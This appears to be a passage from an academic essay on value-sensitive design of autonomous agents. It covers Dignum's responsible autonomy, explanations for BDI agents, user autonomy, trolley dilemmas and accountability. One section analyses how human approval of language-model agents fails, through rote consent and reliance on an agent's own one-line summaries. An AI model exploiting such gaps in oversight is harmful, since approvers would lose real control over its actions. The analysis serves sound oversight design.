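Cranefield and colleagues add a design constraint that conflicting values cannot both be important at once, which they say reflects Schwartz's observations of human behaviour. But Schwartz's own account allows people to hold opposed values. A user can easily be both short of money and worried about the climate, and such a user most needs help choosing between two pizzas.

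The solver doesn't enforce the constraint, so whoever writes the saliences and effects has to maintain it. One of the paper's own tests violates it by making all four values, including wealth and sustainability, equally important. The formula can balance two urgent values, so the model would lose nothing if the constraint were dropped.

### People other than the user

The value tree has no place for indirect stakeholders. All four concrete values belong to the user, even sustainability, which appears as "user's sustainability". The authors begin by asking whether such robots will displace human carers and how to protect users' privacy, but set these questions aside to focus on aligning the system with values. They illustrate value conflict with an employer who increases his profits by paying low wages. Yet the numbers for the "evil" pizza company cover only its price and its effects on the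 environment and the person who eats the pizza. If the company underpaid its staff, the agent would count this only as a saving.

A designer could add fair pay as a fifth value, but its target and salience would still represent how much the user cares about it. If the user didn't care about the staff, fair pay would have no weight. To count the staff as stakeholders in their own right, a designer would need a norm that excludes some providers, or values whose weight the user cannot set to zero. Someone other than the user would have to set these, and the model doesn't specify who.

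### Explaining a choice by valuings

Cranefield and colleagues expected values to make an agent's decisions easier to explain, since a few values can account for many different choices, but they left the explanations to later work. Winikoff, Sidorenko and two colleagues, three of whom were among the original authors, took this up in *Why Bad Coffee?*, a 2021 journal article that they summarised in 2022. The article starts from the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain their actions by beliefs, desires and "valuings", which are positive or negative attitudes towards a particular action or its outcome, such as liking snow. A valuing may come from a general value, but it need not.

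In one example, an academic named Jo wants coffee while visiting another university. He can get bad coffee free from a kitchen if he has a staff card, good coffee free from his colleague Ann's office if she is in, or very good coffee from a shop if he has money. Each option is marked with its quality, cost and distance. Jo cares most about quality, then money, then distance, so the agent can often choose a plan using this order instead of numerical weights.

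When someone asks why the agent did something, the program goes through the goal tree and collects several kinds of reason:

- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made the chosen option possible, and those that ruled out others.
- **Valuings:** a statement that the chosen option was preferred to each one that was available but rejected.
- **Desires:** the goals that the action served.
- **Links:** later steps that the action made possible, as when paying makes it possible to get the coffee.

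The program's explanations also include any options that the agent tried without success. For example, if Ann is out and the agent goes to the shop, the explanation is that the agent had money, Ann was not in her office, and the agent preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

An explanation of this kind would have been a useful check on the meal assistant. Anyone who asked why it chose local pizza over the frozen meal would expect to learn which value the pizza served better. According to the published numbers, desire was the only such value, and it was already above its target.

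### Which explanations people prefer

Winikoff and colleagues tested explanations of the coffee example on 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups, each of which read about a different choice of coffee and ranked five explanations for it. The two that ranked highest were one that combined valuings with beliefs and one that gave a concrete comparison, for instance that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. The explanation that it was the best possible coffee available ranked last, except in the group where the agent had gone to the shop. An explanation that cites a valuing therefore seems to need a comparison that the reader can follow.

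The next study looked at the parts of an explanation separately. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. The 74 participants, recruited largely from among students, ranked five explanations made up of different parts. The most popular gave valuings and beliefs. The researchers then estimated how including each part changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

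| Part of the explanation | Change in the odds of preference |
|---|---|
| Valuings | +1002.3% |
| Beliefs | +127% |
| Desires | +71.6% |
| Links | −68.65% |

Including valuings multiplied the odds by about eleven. The figure for links is less reliable, because only the longest explanation contained them and people may have disliked its length, so Winikoff and Sidorenko don't yet recommend leaving links out. People didn't like the short explanations best either, which counts against earlier systems that gave only one belief or one desire.

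These rankings measure what people like to read, not whether an explanation helps anyone notice a bad decision. SAM's explanation includes its belief that travel time is the most important factor for the user. Someone who walks home for the exercise would know this was wrong, and could correct it if the program allowed. But a valuing gives only the preference the agent acted on, so a reader can't tell whether the user, the programmer or the company that sells the tickets put it there.

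In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether explanations increase trust at all. He compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which explain why the agent did one thing instead of another. In the coffee example, a full explanation of why the agent fetched its own staff card has six parts. Explaining why it did so instead of borrowing a colleague's card takes only two of them: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

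Winikoff recruited participants online and showed them three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median scores on a five-point scale of 3.5 and 3.0 respectively for the robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. However, neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation.

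Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust. He regards the systems in the study as trustworthy, so reduced trust would be a problem there. It would be less clearly a problem for a care robot whose numbers might be wrong. For example, a user may have good reason to trust the robot less after learning that it chose his dinner because somebody set his sustainability target at 100.

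## User autonomy, agent autonomy and responsible autonomy

A meal assistant that orders dinner without human intervention is autonomous in the sense agent researchers usually intend, but its user may have much less autonomy. If he never learns that somebody set his sustainability target at 100, he eats according to priorities he did not choose and cannot correct. "Autonomy" can therefore mean a property of machines or something people value for themselves. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought the second meaning to the first conference on autonomous agents in 1997.

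### User autonomy

In *User Autonomy*, written for a workshop on computer design, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Their example was a colleague, whom they called Jim, who had welcomed video-conferencing into his office. After his first session, he found that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he could not know whether someone was still watching or listening. He attached an index card to the camera that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone. The equipment had worked very well for talking to people far away, so a performance test would not have revealed the problem.

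The following year, Friedman and Nissenbaum applied the idea to agents in *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997). Researchers at the time judged agents on competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. Friedman and Nissenbaum proposed user autonomy as an essential complement to these criteria, since an agent might do well on all of them and still leave its users unable to do what they want.

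Their framework includes four ways in which software can undermine a user's autonomy. A program that filters e-mail could do so in all four:

1. It lacks a capability that the user needs. The filter deletes unwanted messages, and he has no way to exempt his doctor's.
2. It has the capability, but using it is too complicated. He could exempt the doctor only by writing a rule in a notation that takes a week to learn.
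3. It hides how it works. Messages disappear, and he cannot find out on what basis.
4. It comes with false information about itself. The packaging promises that the filter removes only advertising, but it also removes newsletters he subscribed to.

Friedman and Nissenbaum described the hidden workings of mail and news filters. A filter that learns from its user may give very good results while concealing critical assumptions about what to collect and discard. Some agents of the 1990s explained a recommendation by pointing to another situation in which they had recommended something similar. The user still couldn't see the underlying rule, so he couldn't tell whether the filter applied his principles or its choices had only matched them so far.

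They also accepted that designers may sometimes limit a user's autonomy. Safety is one reason, because some users have bad intentions and others have poor judgement. A less obvious case came from software that taught US Navy trainees to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and trainees who explored them came to understand the plant well. The Navy wanted them to learn only the standard procedure, because people rotate through the jobs and a shared procedure helps them communicate. Under stress, they are also more likely to complete a fixed procedure. But if part of the plant breaks, a sailor who knows only that procedure may be unable to start it. Both sides had reasonable arguments, and they disagreed about which kind of control a sailor needs.

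Designers can also protect the wrong kind of autonomy. *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports Janna van Grunsven and Sabine Roeser's criticism that much technology for disabled people is designed to let them live as much like everyone else as possible, although they may have found their own ways of doing things and their own idea of independence. An elderly man who is glad to have a machine cook for him may not want one that coaches him to cook for himself.

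The four faults in the mail filter all obstruct goals the user already has, but software can also change his goals. Van de Poel and colleagues describe a simulation of a book recommender in which hidden influence could shift users' preferences away from their original intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether this reduces autonomy. Some hold that a manipulated person acts for reasons that are not authentically his, while Klenk and Hancock reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. The 1996 definition doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on which goals count as one's own, and everybody gets some goals from other people. A practical test is whether the reader would keep his new taste in books after learning how he acquired it, which he can learn only if the recommender doesn't hide how it works.

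### Agent autonomy

Agent autonomy means acting without direct human control. It comes in degrees, as Erickson noted, and designers can choose how much to give an agent. Agent autonomy doesn't require an agent to have good goals or to understand its goals. Van de Poel and colleagues call a robot vacuum cleaner's autonomy "functional" and contrast it with human autonomy, which requires deliberation and enough control over one's impulses to act on reasons.

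More agent autonomy can mean less user autonomy. Suppose a mail filter puts doubtful messages in a folder, which the user reviews each evening. The maker then updates the filter to delete these messages at once, using patterns it has learned. The filter now acts more independently, but the user no longer decides which messages to keep and cannot see what was deleted.

User autonomy and agent autonomy do not always conflict, though. Suppose the filter deletes messages just as promptly, but follows rules the user wrote and can change, and keeps a copy of each message for thirty days with a note of the rule that caught it. It still works all day without him. He has decided what counts as unwanted, he can correct mistakes, and he has his evening free. People often delegate tasks they could do themselves because they would rather spend the time on something else. Van de Poel and colleagues cite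 a similar view, that a system may take over control as long as it doesn't diminish the person's autonomy.

| | Little user autonomy | Much user autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Little agent autonomy** | Jim's camera, with no off switch | A mail program that sorts messages only on command |
| **Much agent autonomy** | A filter that deletes messages by hidden rules | A filter that follows the user's own rules and keeps copies |

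Jim's camera took a decision away from him even though it was not an agent. Making agents less autonomous is therefore an unreliable way to protect their users. A designer has to ask which decisions matter to the user, and whether the user can still make or reverse them.

Van de Poel and colleagues also connect human autonomy with responsibility, in the sense that people should be able to give reasons for their choices. A man whose filter has deleted his sister's invitation without his knowledge cannot give a reason for ignoring it, because either someone else made that choice or no one did.

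### Responsible autonomy and three levels of morality

Dignum focused on the machine's autonomy. AI systems were increasingly acting without direct human control, and she wanted designers to settle who makes morally relevant decisions, who sets the values behind them, and who answers for the results. She calls this approach responsible autonomy.

Dignum begins with three levels of ethical behaviour, which she takes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008). Tools, such as search engines, are at the lowest level. They have neither autonomy nor social awareness, but their design incorporates their engineers' values, which gives them "operational" morality. Assistants, at the next level, can act independently in open environments. They have "functional" morality, meaning they respond to ethically relevant features of a situation by following hard-wired rules. Dignum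 puts most agents that follow norms in this group. Artificial moral agents, at the top level, could reflect on their own moral behaviour, argue about it and adjust it to their partners and the context.

The meal assistant that Dignum designed with Cranefield and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It does more than follow a fixed rule, because it weighs health against pleasure while it runs, but it cannot question the weights or argue about them. The levels are hard to apply because they combine how independently a system acts with how well it reasons about morality, and these need not increase together. An agent could trade shares for weeks without any moral reasoning, and a chatbot that only answers questions can discuss ethics at length.

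Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, separately from its capability and the environment in which it operates. On this view, a developer could build a very capable agent and still require it to ask before it sends any money.

### Four places to put a moral decision

Dignum then describes four mechanisms for making a moral decision. They differ in where the decision takes place and what they require of the software.

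| Mechanism | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person decides, or supervises and can intervene | Reasoning in real time, keeping the person aware of the situation, explanations, and a readable account of the system's internal state |
| Regulation | The environment keeps the system out of moral dilemmas | A formal link from values to norms to behaviour, and institutions for monitoring and control; the moral reasoning can happen in advance |
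| Artificial moral agent | The system evaluates the moral consequences of its own decisions | The same formal link, rules for reasoning, supervised learning of morality, and reasoning in real time |
| Random choice | The system picks an option by chance | Dignum lists no requirements |

She matches human control to tools, regulation to assistants, and moral reasoning to artificial moral agents. Random choice could apply to a system at any level. The mechanisms also differ in who is accountable and who is responsible for the outcome.

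Human control covers two different arrangements. An autopilot acts under a person's supervision, while what Dignum calls a "guardian angel" is a system that supervises what a person does. Someone who drives her own car while a program watches for hazards makes hundreds of decisions on a journey, but someone watching an autopilot may make none.

Her example of regulation is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles. The designers do the moral reasoning in advance, so the cars need to do little of it themselves.

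Dignum suggests that artificial moral agents could use machine learning to classify actions as right or wrong, much as it is used to distinguish cats from dogs. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is. People who label training photographs nearly always agree on which ones show cats, but they would agree much less on moral dilemmas, so a program trained on their labels would learn the opinions of whoever labelled the data.

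Random choice can spare a system from deliberately choosing between two wrong options. This is attractive when two patients with equal claims need the last dose of a medicine, because a lottery favours neither. But somebody still has to set the odds, which is a moral decision. Suppose a system can save either five people or one. A coin toss leads to three deaths on average. If the odds of saving each group are proportional to its size, the five survive with a probability of 5/6, and the average falls to about 1.7. Dignum also mentions evidence that people under time pressure tend to choose justice and fairness over careful reasoning, and suggests implementing this as a weak form of randomness, although a consistent tendency towards fairness is hardly random.

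### The trolley case

Dignum tests her scheme on the trolley problem, which she credits to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In it, a runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to a track. An observer can pull a lever to send it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Dignum uses the case to represent many decisions that machines might face, such as a rescue robot's choice of whom to help first.

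Dignum considers three schools of ethics. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so a consequentialist agent would pull the lever to save as many lives as possible. Deontologists judge an action by whether it follows a moral rule. A deontological agent would consult traffic laws and perhaps human rights. Dignum thinks an agent guided by human rights would leave the lever alone, because nobody may decide over the lives of others. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Dignum's virtuous agent would take no action, since a virtuous person does not deliberately do harm.

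Choosing a theory doesn't determine the decision, because the agent also needs values to apply it. Suppose the person on the second track is the agent's owner. A consequentialist agent that counts each stranger as 1 and the owner as $w$ pulls the lever only if $w < 5$. The decisions might then be as follows:

| Theory | Every life counts equally ($w = 1$) | The owner counts ten times as much ($w = 10$) |
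|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Pull the lever: a loss of 1 is less than 5 | Leave it: a loss of 5 is less than 10 |
| Deontology, with a rule against killing | Leave it | Leave it |
| Virtue ethics, as Dignum applies it | Leave it | Leave it |

When every life counts equally, whether the agent pulls the lever depends on its ethical theory. A consequentialist agent's decision depends on the weight given to each life. These weights don't affect a deontological agent's decision, but its designers need values to choose its rules, and a rule to minimise deaths would make it pull the lever.

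Dignum illustrates the effect of values with a self-driving car. She thinks that prioritising hedonism will more likely protect the passenger, and that prioritising benevolence can lead the car to protect pedestrians. Her use of benevolence fits poorly with Schwartz's theory, from which she takes the term. For Schwartz, benevolence is concern for people one is close to, which might well favour the passenger over strangers in the road. Universalism would be a better reason to protect the pedestrians. Programmers who relied only on the names of the values could easily build a car that does not behave as intended.

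The theories also need different software. A consequentialist agent has to reason about the effects of its actions, for which Dignum suggests dynamic logic, a logic of how actions change a situation. A deontological agent has to compare its possible actions with norms, which requires deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. An agent based on virtue ethics would have to reason about its own motives, cope with regret, and apply what it had learned to new dilemmas. None of these agents could collect all the relevant information in time. The consequences of an action also continue indefinitely, so designers have to decide how far ahead the agent predicts. This is another moral choice, since an agent that predicts only ten seconds ahead will consider the victims of a crash but not a patient whose ambulance is delayed by it.

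Designers could survey the public to find out which values the agent should have. Dignum warns that what people accept may not be morally acceptable, and that in studies of such dilemmas people choose differently as members of the public than as owners of the vehicle. She suggests using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers principles such as harm, fairness and authority, to determine moral acceptability. But a questionnaire records what its respondents believe, so it has the same limitation as any other survey. Her other suggestion, combining surveys with ethical theory, is better, but somebody must still decide what to do when the two disagree.

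### What people expect of robots

Research that Dignum cites suggests that the public would not always want a robot to do what a good person would do in its place. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared moral judgements about humans and robots in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the story, a human or robot could sacrifice one person to save several others. Participants judged whether this was permissible, whether the agent's choice was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

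Participants more strongly expected robots than humans to make the sacrifice, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not making it. They generally thought a human was permitted to make it, but they blamed humans more for making it than for doing nothing.

Later work supports and qualifies the finding. In *Which robot am I thinking about?* (2016), Malle and colleagues again found that people blamed humans more for acting than for not acting when one death would save four. Participants appeared to be imagining a mechanical robot, so the results may not carry over to robots that look human. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz made the comparison in both Japan and the United States and found parallel patterns of blame. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments, from which researchers concluded that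 people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

People do not judge robots only by how many lives they save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to rescue somebody rather than stand by. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. Malle's participants may have objected as much to a robot standing by as to one letting more people die.

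These findings matter for the choice between Dignum's mechanisms. Suppose a railway replaces the person at the lever with a robot and programs it to do nothing, as most operators did. People might have shown the operators some understanding, but they might blame the robot more for the same inaction. Moving a decision from a person to a machine can therefore change which decision people will accept. However, the experiments don't show which decision is right, and people who read a short story online may judge a real accident differently.

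### Dilemmas as a test

Dignum concedes that the trolley problem is hypothetical and has no direct practical application, and she holds that such dilemmas have no optimal solution. This makes them a poor test of a machine. If one respectable theory supports pulling the lever and another supports leaving it, neither action counts as a failure, so the test can show only whether the agent follows the theory its designers chose.

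The trolley problem also fixes facts that designers could ordinarily change, such as the trolley's lack of working brakes. Dignum's medicine dispenser poses a similar dilemma because it has too little medicine for two patients, but its designers could have made it order more when stocks ran low or warn a nurse the day before. The most useful decisions come before the machine has to choose. Dignum partly acknowledges this when she writes that societal, legal and physical infrastructures also help determine what happens at the lever.

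Her example of a care robot that must choose between a user's desires and the best care is a better test because the choice comes up every day, the user can object, and the robot can act differently the next day. Designers can observe whether the user is healthier or feels bullied, and revise the system. Dilemmas are useful for making a team state its priorities, but a team that spends its time on them may never ask who can see the mail filter's rules.

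### Regulating the environment

Keeping machines out of dilemmas seems more promising. Dignum's regulation makes deviation impossible, which Noriega and colleagues call regimentation. On a smart highway, the infrastructure could keep cars far enough apart that none has to choose between hitting the car in front and swerving into the next lane.

Designing the environment to avoid dilemmas works as far as somebody controls what enters it. A highway authority can fence off a motorway and ban pedestrians, though it cannot prevent a burst tyre. Fencing off a village street where children play would take the street away from them. Excluding people to avoid dilemmas is itself a decision about whose interests count, and those excluded are often indirect stakeholders whom nobody consulted.

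Constraints can also conflict with each other. In Silva Junior and colleagues' body-sensor network, the engineers wrote the tracking rules in advance to guide the system, but conflicts between those rules produced the dilemma.

Even a perfectly regulated highway would require moral choices elsewhere. If safe distances limit the number of cars, some drivers have to wait at the entrance, and somebody must decide whether a nurse on her way to work may go ahead of a family on holiday. But it helps to make such choices at the design stage, because the people who write the rule have weeks rather than seconds to decide, and they can consult those affected and publish their reasons. Regulation is the mechanism that leaves the most room for the methods of value-sensitive design.

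### The supervising human

Dignum's condition for human control is that the person must have enough information when she has to intervene. Human control seems the safest mechanism because a person makes the final decision, but someone who has watched an autopilot perform well for three hours may not understand an emergency before it is over. The system's last few actions may also have left her nothing to decide, even though she is formally in control.

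Agents built on large language models, which can operate websites and write and run programs, have made this problem common. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for such agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the agent's work, while an observer mostly watches it. Dignum's scheme could count all five as human control, so the newer classification is more useful to developers deciding how much to leave to the user. Only observing users at work would show whether they perform these roles well.

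Approvers may not read each request carefully. In the cookie project, Friedman and colleagues found that too many requests for consent can make people accept or decline by rote. If an office agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 500 would do harm, a harmful request arrives about every five working days. An approver who reads only one request in ten with any care would catch about one harmful request every ten weeks and miss nine others, yet every action the agent took would be recorded as approved by a human.

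The developer could have the agent ask for approval only before risky actions. The approver would then have time to read each request, but she would depend on the developer's rules, or the agent's judgement, to decide what counts as risky. She would never see a harmful action that the agent had classified as routine. Explanations may help, but Winikoff's studies did not test whether they would let an approver spot the one harmful request.

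Friedman and Nissenbaum's four faults provide a practical test of whether a supervisor really decides. She must be able to stop or reverse the action, with controls simple enough to use in the time available. She also needs to see the basis for the agent's proposal and an accurate description of what it will do. Dignum's requirements for human control cover awareness and explanation but do not include a means of stopping the system. Suppose a language-model agent has written a 300-line program and asks permission to run it, with a one-line summary that it also wrote. The approver can stop the action by clicking "deny", but unless she can read the program and has time to, she can base her decision only on the summary.

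## Accountability, responsibility and transparency

When an approver clicks "allow" on a program she cannot read, the log records her approval, but this doesn't determine whether she, the developer or the company that sold the agent should answer for any harm the program does. In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum proposed accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART) as design principles for such questions. They complement autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, which researchers often use to characterise AI systems. Her definitions of the ART principles changed within that paper and again in later articles, which affects who has to answer for what a machine does.

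### The definitions and how they changed

In the paper's introduction, accountability means someone can derive a decision from the algorithms and data behind it. The system must therefore represent the values and norms that hold where it operates. Responsibility is a chain that links the decision to the agent's user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed, even if the machine was the direct cause. Transparency means people can inspect the algorithms and data, including where the data came from.

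Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a mortgage. Under these definitions, the bank should be able to show which rule and which figures led to the refusal (accountability). It should be able to name the manager who set the income limit and the firm that supplied the software (responsibility). An auditor should be able to examine the program and the records it learned from (transparency).

Later in the same paper, Dignum ties accountability to answerability, blameworthiness and liability, which apply more naturally to people and organisations than to a decision. Responsibility now means being in charge, or being the cause of a success or failure. An investigator using the first definition has to look beyond the machine for the people who contributed, while one using the second could stop at the machine.

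Three months later, Dignum (2017) revised the definitions in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, published in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The article defines responsibility as the role of people, together with a system's capability to answer for its decisions and identify errors. Her shorter ITU article, *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, specifies that these people are those who develop, manufacture, sell and use AI systems.

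| Version | Accountability | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017, introduction | People can derive the decision from algorithms and data | A chain from the agent's decision to user, owner, manufacturer and developer | People can inspect algorithms and data |
| June 2017, later section | Answerability, blameworthiness and liability | Being in charge, or being the cause | Openness of data, processes and results |
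| September 2017 | Explaining and justifying decisions to users and others | The role of people, and the system's capability to answer for its decisions | People can describe, inspect and reproduce how the system decides |
| Before May 2018 | Explaining and answering for one's own actions, with a link to liability | The role of those who develop, make, sell and use the system, and its capability to answer | As in September 2017 |

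Much of the confusion comes from the word "answer". Answering for a decision came under accountability in June 2017 and under responsibility in September, and the shorter ITU article puts it under both. Other writers often don't separate the two. According to *The ART Principles*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics, counted accountability and responsibility as a single principle, and found it in 71% of them.

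The candidates for blame also vary between texts. For a self-driving car that harms a pedestrian, the ITU journal article lists the builder of the sensors, the builder of the software, the authorities who allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings, and the car itself, because its behaviour comes from its own learning. The shorter article omits the car and states that an artefact is not accountable. The March version of Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design* (2018) lists the car again. Dignum's 2019 book, like the shorter article, ties responsibility to people, so her emphasis moved towards people, but not steadily.

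*Responsible Autonomy* also assigns the principles to three of its mechanisms for making moral decisions:

| Mechanism | Accountability | Responsibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| User control | The user | The user | The user |
| Regulation | Institutions | Institutions | The system, as a requirement |
| Artificial moral agent | The system, by explaining | The system, by deliberating | The system, as a requirement |

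User control leaves too much to users, who can't make a system transparent on their own. Regulation is easier to put into practice because institutions can pay damages and change their rules, and auditors can check the system from outside, as in the glass-box approach.

### "Not accountable but responsible"

Dignum's most contentious claim is that an algorithm that makes a moral decision by itself can be "not accountable but responsible". Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

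1. Being responsible for an outcome means being in charge of it or causing it.
2. A machine that acts without direct human control can be the direct cause of an outcome.
3. The machine may be unable to explain its decision or answer for it.
4. It can therefore be responsible for the outcome without being accountable for it.

She contrasts this with chief executives who have called themselves accountable for business decisions but not responsible for possible fraud, and cites an interview with Kenneth Lay of Enron.

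The conclusion is harmless if "responsible" means only "the cause". In that sense, a loose roof tile is responsible for the windscreen it breaks. But people who ask who is responsible usually want to know who deserves blame, who must pay or who has to put things right, and finding the cause doesn't answer any of these questions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from Dubnick, a scholar of public administration. Two people meet on a bus because a third leaves the seat between them empty, and they later marry. The third passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody would call him to account for it. Moral responsibility also depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do.

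Dignum's treatment of random choice suggests that her account of responsibility needs more than causation. She says that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible when a system picks an option by chance. Yet a robot that tosses a coin and then pulls the lever causes the death as directly as one that deliberates first, so if causation were enough, it would be responsible too. Assigning responsibility to moral agents "by deliberation" offers a better reason for treating the two robots differently. But it undermines the case for holding a learning system responsible when it can't explain itself, since nobody can tell whether such a system deliberated about anything moral.

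Cranefield and Oren report two philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. The first holds that a person is responsible if it is appropriate to react to her with attitudes such as resentment. The second requires her action to be connected to her capacity for evaluative judgement, so that others can ask her to justify it. The meal assistant comes closer to meeting the second condition than a roof tile does, but asking it to justify weights that somebody else wrote would be pointless.

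Dignum's phrase is much less puzzling given how managers use the same words. In a RACI matrix, a chart of who does what in a project, the responsible people do the work, while a single accountable person has the final say. A machine could easily be responsible but not accountable in this sense, as long as the chart names the accountable person.

Without that name, a company can use the machine as an excuse. According to the Edinburgh slides, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The argument failed, on the grounds that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page.

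### Makers, owners and many hands

Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime take the opposite view in *Just an Artifact*, a 2011 paper that Dignum cites. They regard a machine as an artefact, so the people who make and own it have to answer for what it does. Dignum describes their position as placing all the responsibility on the developer. One advantage of this view is that somebody can always be found to pay, apologise or change the design.

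Dignum replies that the chain of responsibility is getting longer. She grants that AI systems are artefacts that their owners or users control and are responsible for, but adds that a system that adapts to its surroundings can have consequences that nobody could predict or direct. Unpredictability is a weaker excuse than it seems. A farmer can't predict when his bull will charge, but he knows enough to build a fence. A company that releases an agent it can't predict likewise knows that the agent needs limits and somebody to watch it.

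The length of the chain is a more serious difficulty. When a group causes harm, it can be hard or even impossible to determine which member was responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian in the rain. The sensor maker had stated that the sensors detect people only within 50 metres in wet weather, but the software firm had designed the braking to rely on detection at 80 metres. The authorities had tested the car only on dry roads, and the owner had chosen the fastest setting. Each of them can point to someone else's decision without which the accident would not have happened.

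Dignum's chain would reveal all four decisions, but it wouldn't divide the blame among them. It helps to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Philosophers call such a duty forward-looking responsibility, as opposed to backward-looking responsibility for what has already happened. If the authorities had made the software firm responsible for braking in all weathers, the firm would have had a strong reason to read the sensor maker's figures.

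The person with the duty also needs the means to carry it out. Baldoni and colleagues build this into rules for software agents that join an organisation. As Cranefield and Oren explain, an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and it may first state what resources it needs. If it asks for too little and the organisation agrees, the agent is accountable for the failure, because it declared that an impossible goal was possible. The rule would also be fair to people if they were really free to refuse the goal.

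### Consent before an agent acts

Munindar Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* classes Dignum's 2017 paper and 2019 book as work on design methods and development practices. Singh asks how an agent can act responsibly once it is running and its decisions affect other people, and answers that the agent should have their consent.

Singh gives the example of an agent that helps Alice share photographs. Posting a picture of her with her friends affects their privacy as well as hers, so even if Alice has agreed, the agent must also obtain her friends' consent, explicitly or otherwise. Singh generalises this into an ideal that anyone whom an action might harm should consent to it first. Alice's agent would then have to consult its indirect stakeholders, as value-sensitive design calls them, every time it acted, whereas designers using Friedman's method consult them during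 the design.

Singh judges consent by three standards adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The objective standard is that the person communicates her consent and gives it without coercion. The subjective standard is that she is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent, and has true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to. The practical standard is that the rules allow her to consent (she must be old enough, for example) and that the person asking neither misleads her nor has power over her.

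Several of these criteria resemble those Friedman's group used for browser cookies, but Singh's requirement about power makes his test harder to pass. Software companies commonly follow the doctrine of "notice and choice", telling users what data they collect and asking them to agree. Users often accept because the terms are complex and they can't negotiate them. A company could therefore describe its practices accurately and have millions of users click "agree" without obtaining valid consent.

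He also borrows a distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. Someone who causes harm without the other person's real consent does wrong, while someone who acts without believing that he has consent is culpable. Either can occur without the other. If a friend taps "agree" by mistake and Alice then posts the picture, Alice has wronged her friend but is not culpable. If Alice posts it without checking, she is culpable even if the friend would have been delighted.

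Taken literally, the ideal of consent would let one person block almost anything. For instance, a corrupt official could refuse to let a journalist's agent publish evidence against him. Singh allows community norms to determine when consent is necessary, and those norms would have to settle such cases. He offers a research agenda rather than an algorithm, so nobody can yet say how well agents would handle these cases. Even if every friend agrees to the photograph, a stranger may misuse it, and somebody then has to find out what happened and decide what to do about it.

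### Agents that call one another to account

Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in that work themselves. They begin with a warning about the word. A review of 217 articles about the accountability of non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions of it. From several disciplines they extract a common core: accountability is a relationship in which one party, the accountor, has to give an account of its conduct to another, the accountee, who has the power to demand one. It covers a limited domain, such as a particular task. The process starts when the accountee notices a failure or poor performance, and then has three phases:

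1. **Information:** the accountor reports what it did.
2. **Debate:** the accountee questions the report, and the accountor defends or corrects it.
3. **Judgement:** the accountee decides whether the accountor is at fault and what should follow.

The accountee can impose a punishment, have the error corrected, order compensation, or change the rules so that the failure does not happen again.

Their fictional example is a team of robots and drones from several countries that helps after an earthquake. A supply robot is blocking a rescue robot, so it agrees to take another route, which should delay it by an hour. On the new route it meets an obstacle that is not on its map. Another robot has to clear the debris, the supplies arrive several hours late, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

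The human operator asks the supply robot for an account. It gives its route and explains that the rescue robot needed the direct route, and the rescue robot confirms this. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial map. The robot cites a norm that allows such requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the robot's map is at least a day old. Its mission had a high enough priority, but its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour for all robots, orders more frequent mapping, and sends a large drone with the urgent supplies.

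To free the mapping drones for this, the operator postpones their maintenance. A few days later, several of them stop working. The operator's supervisor asks for an account, finds that the operator did not consult a maintenance technician, and makes such consultation compulsory. The best feature of the example is that the person who judged the robots has to answer for the remedy.

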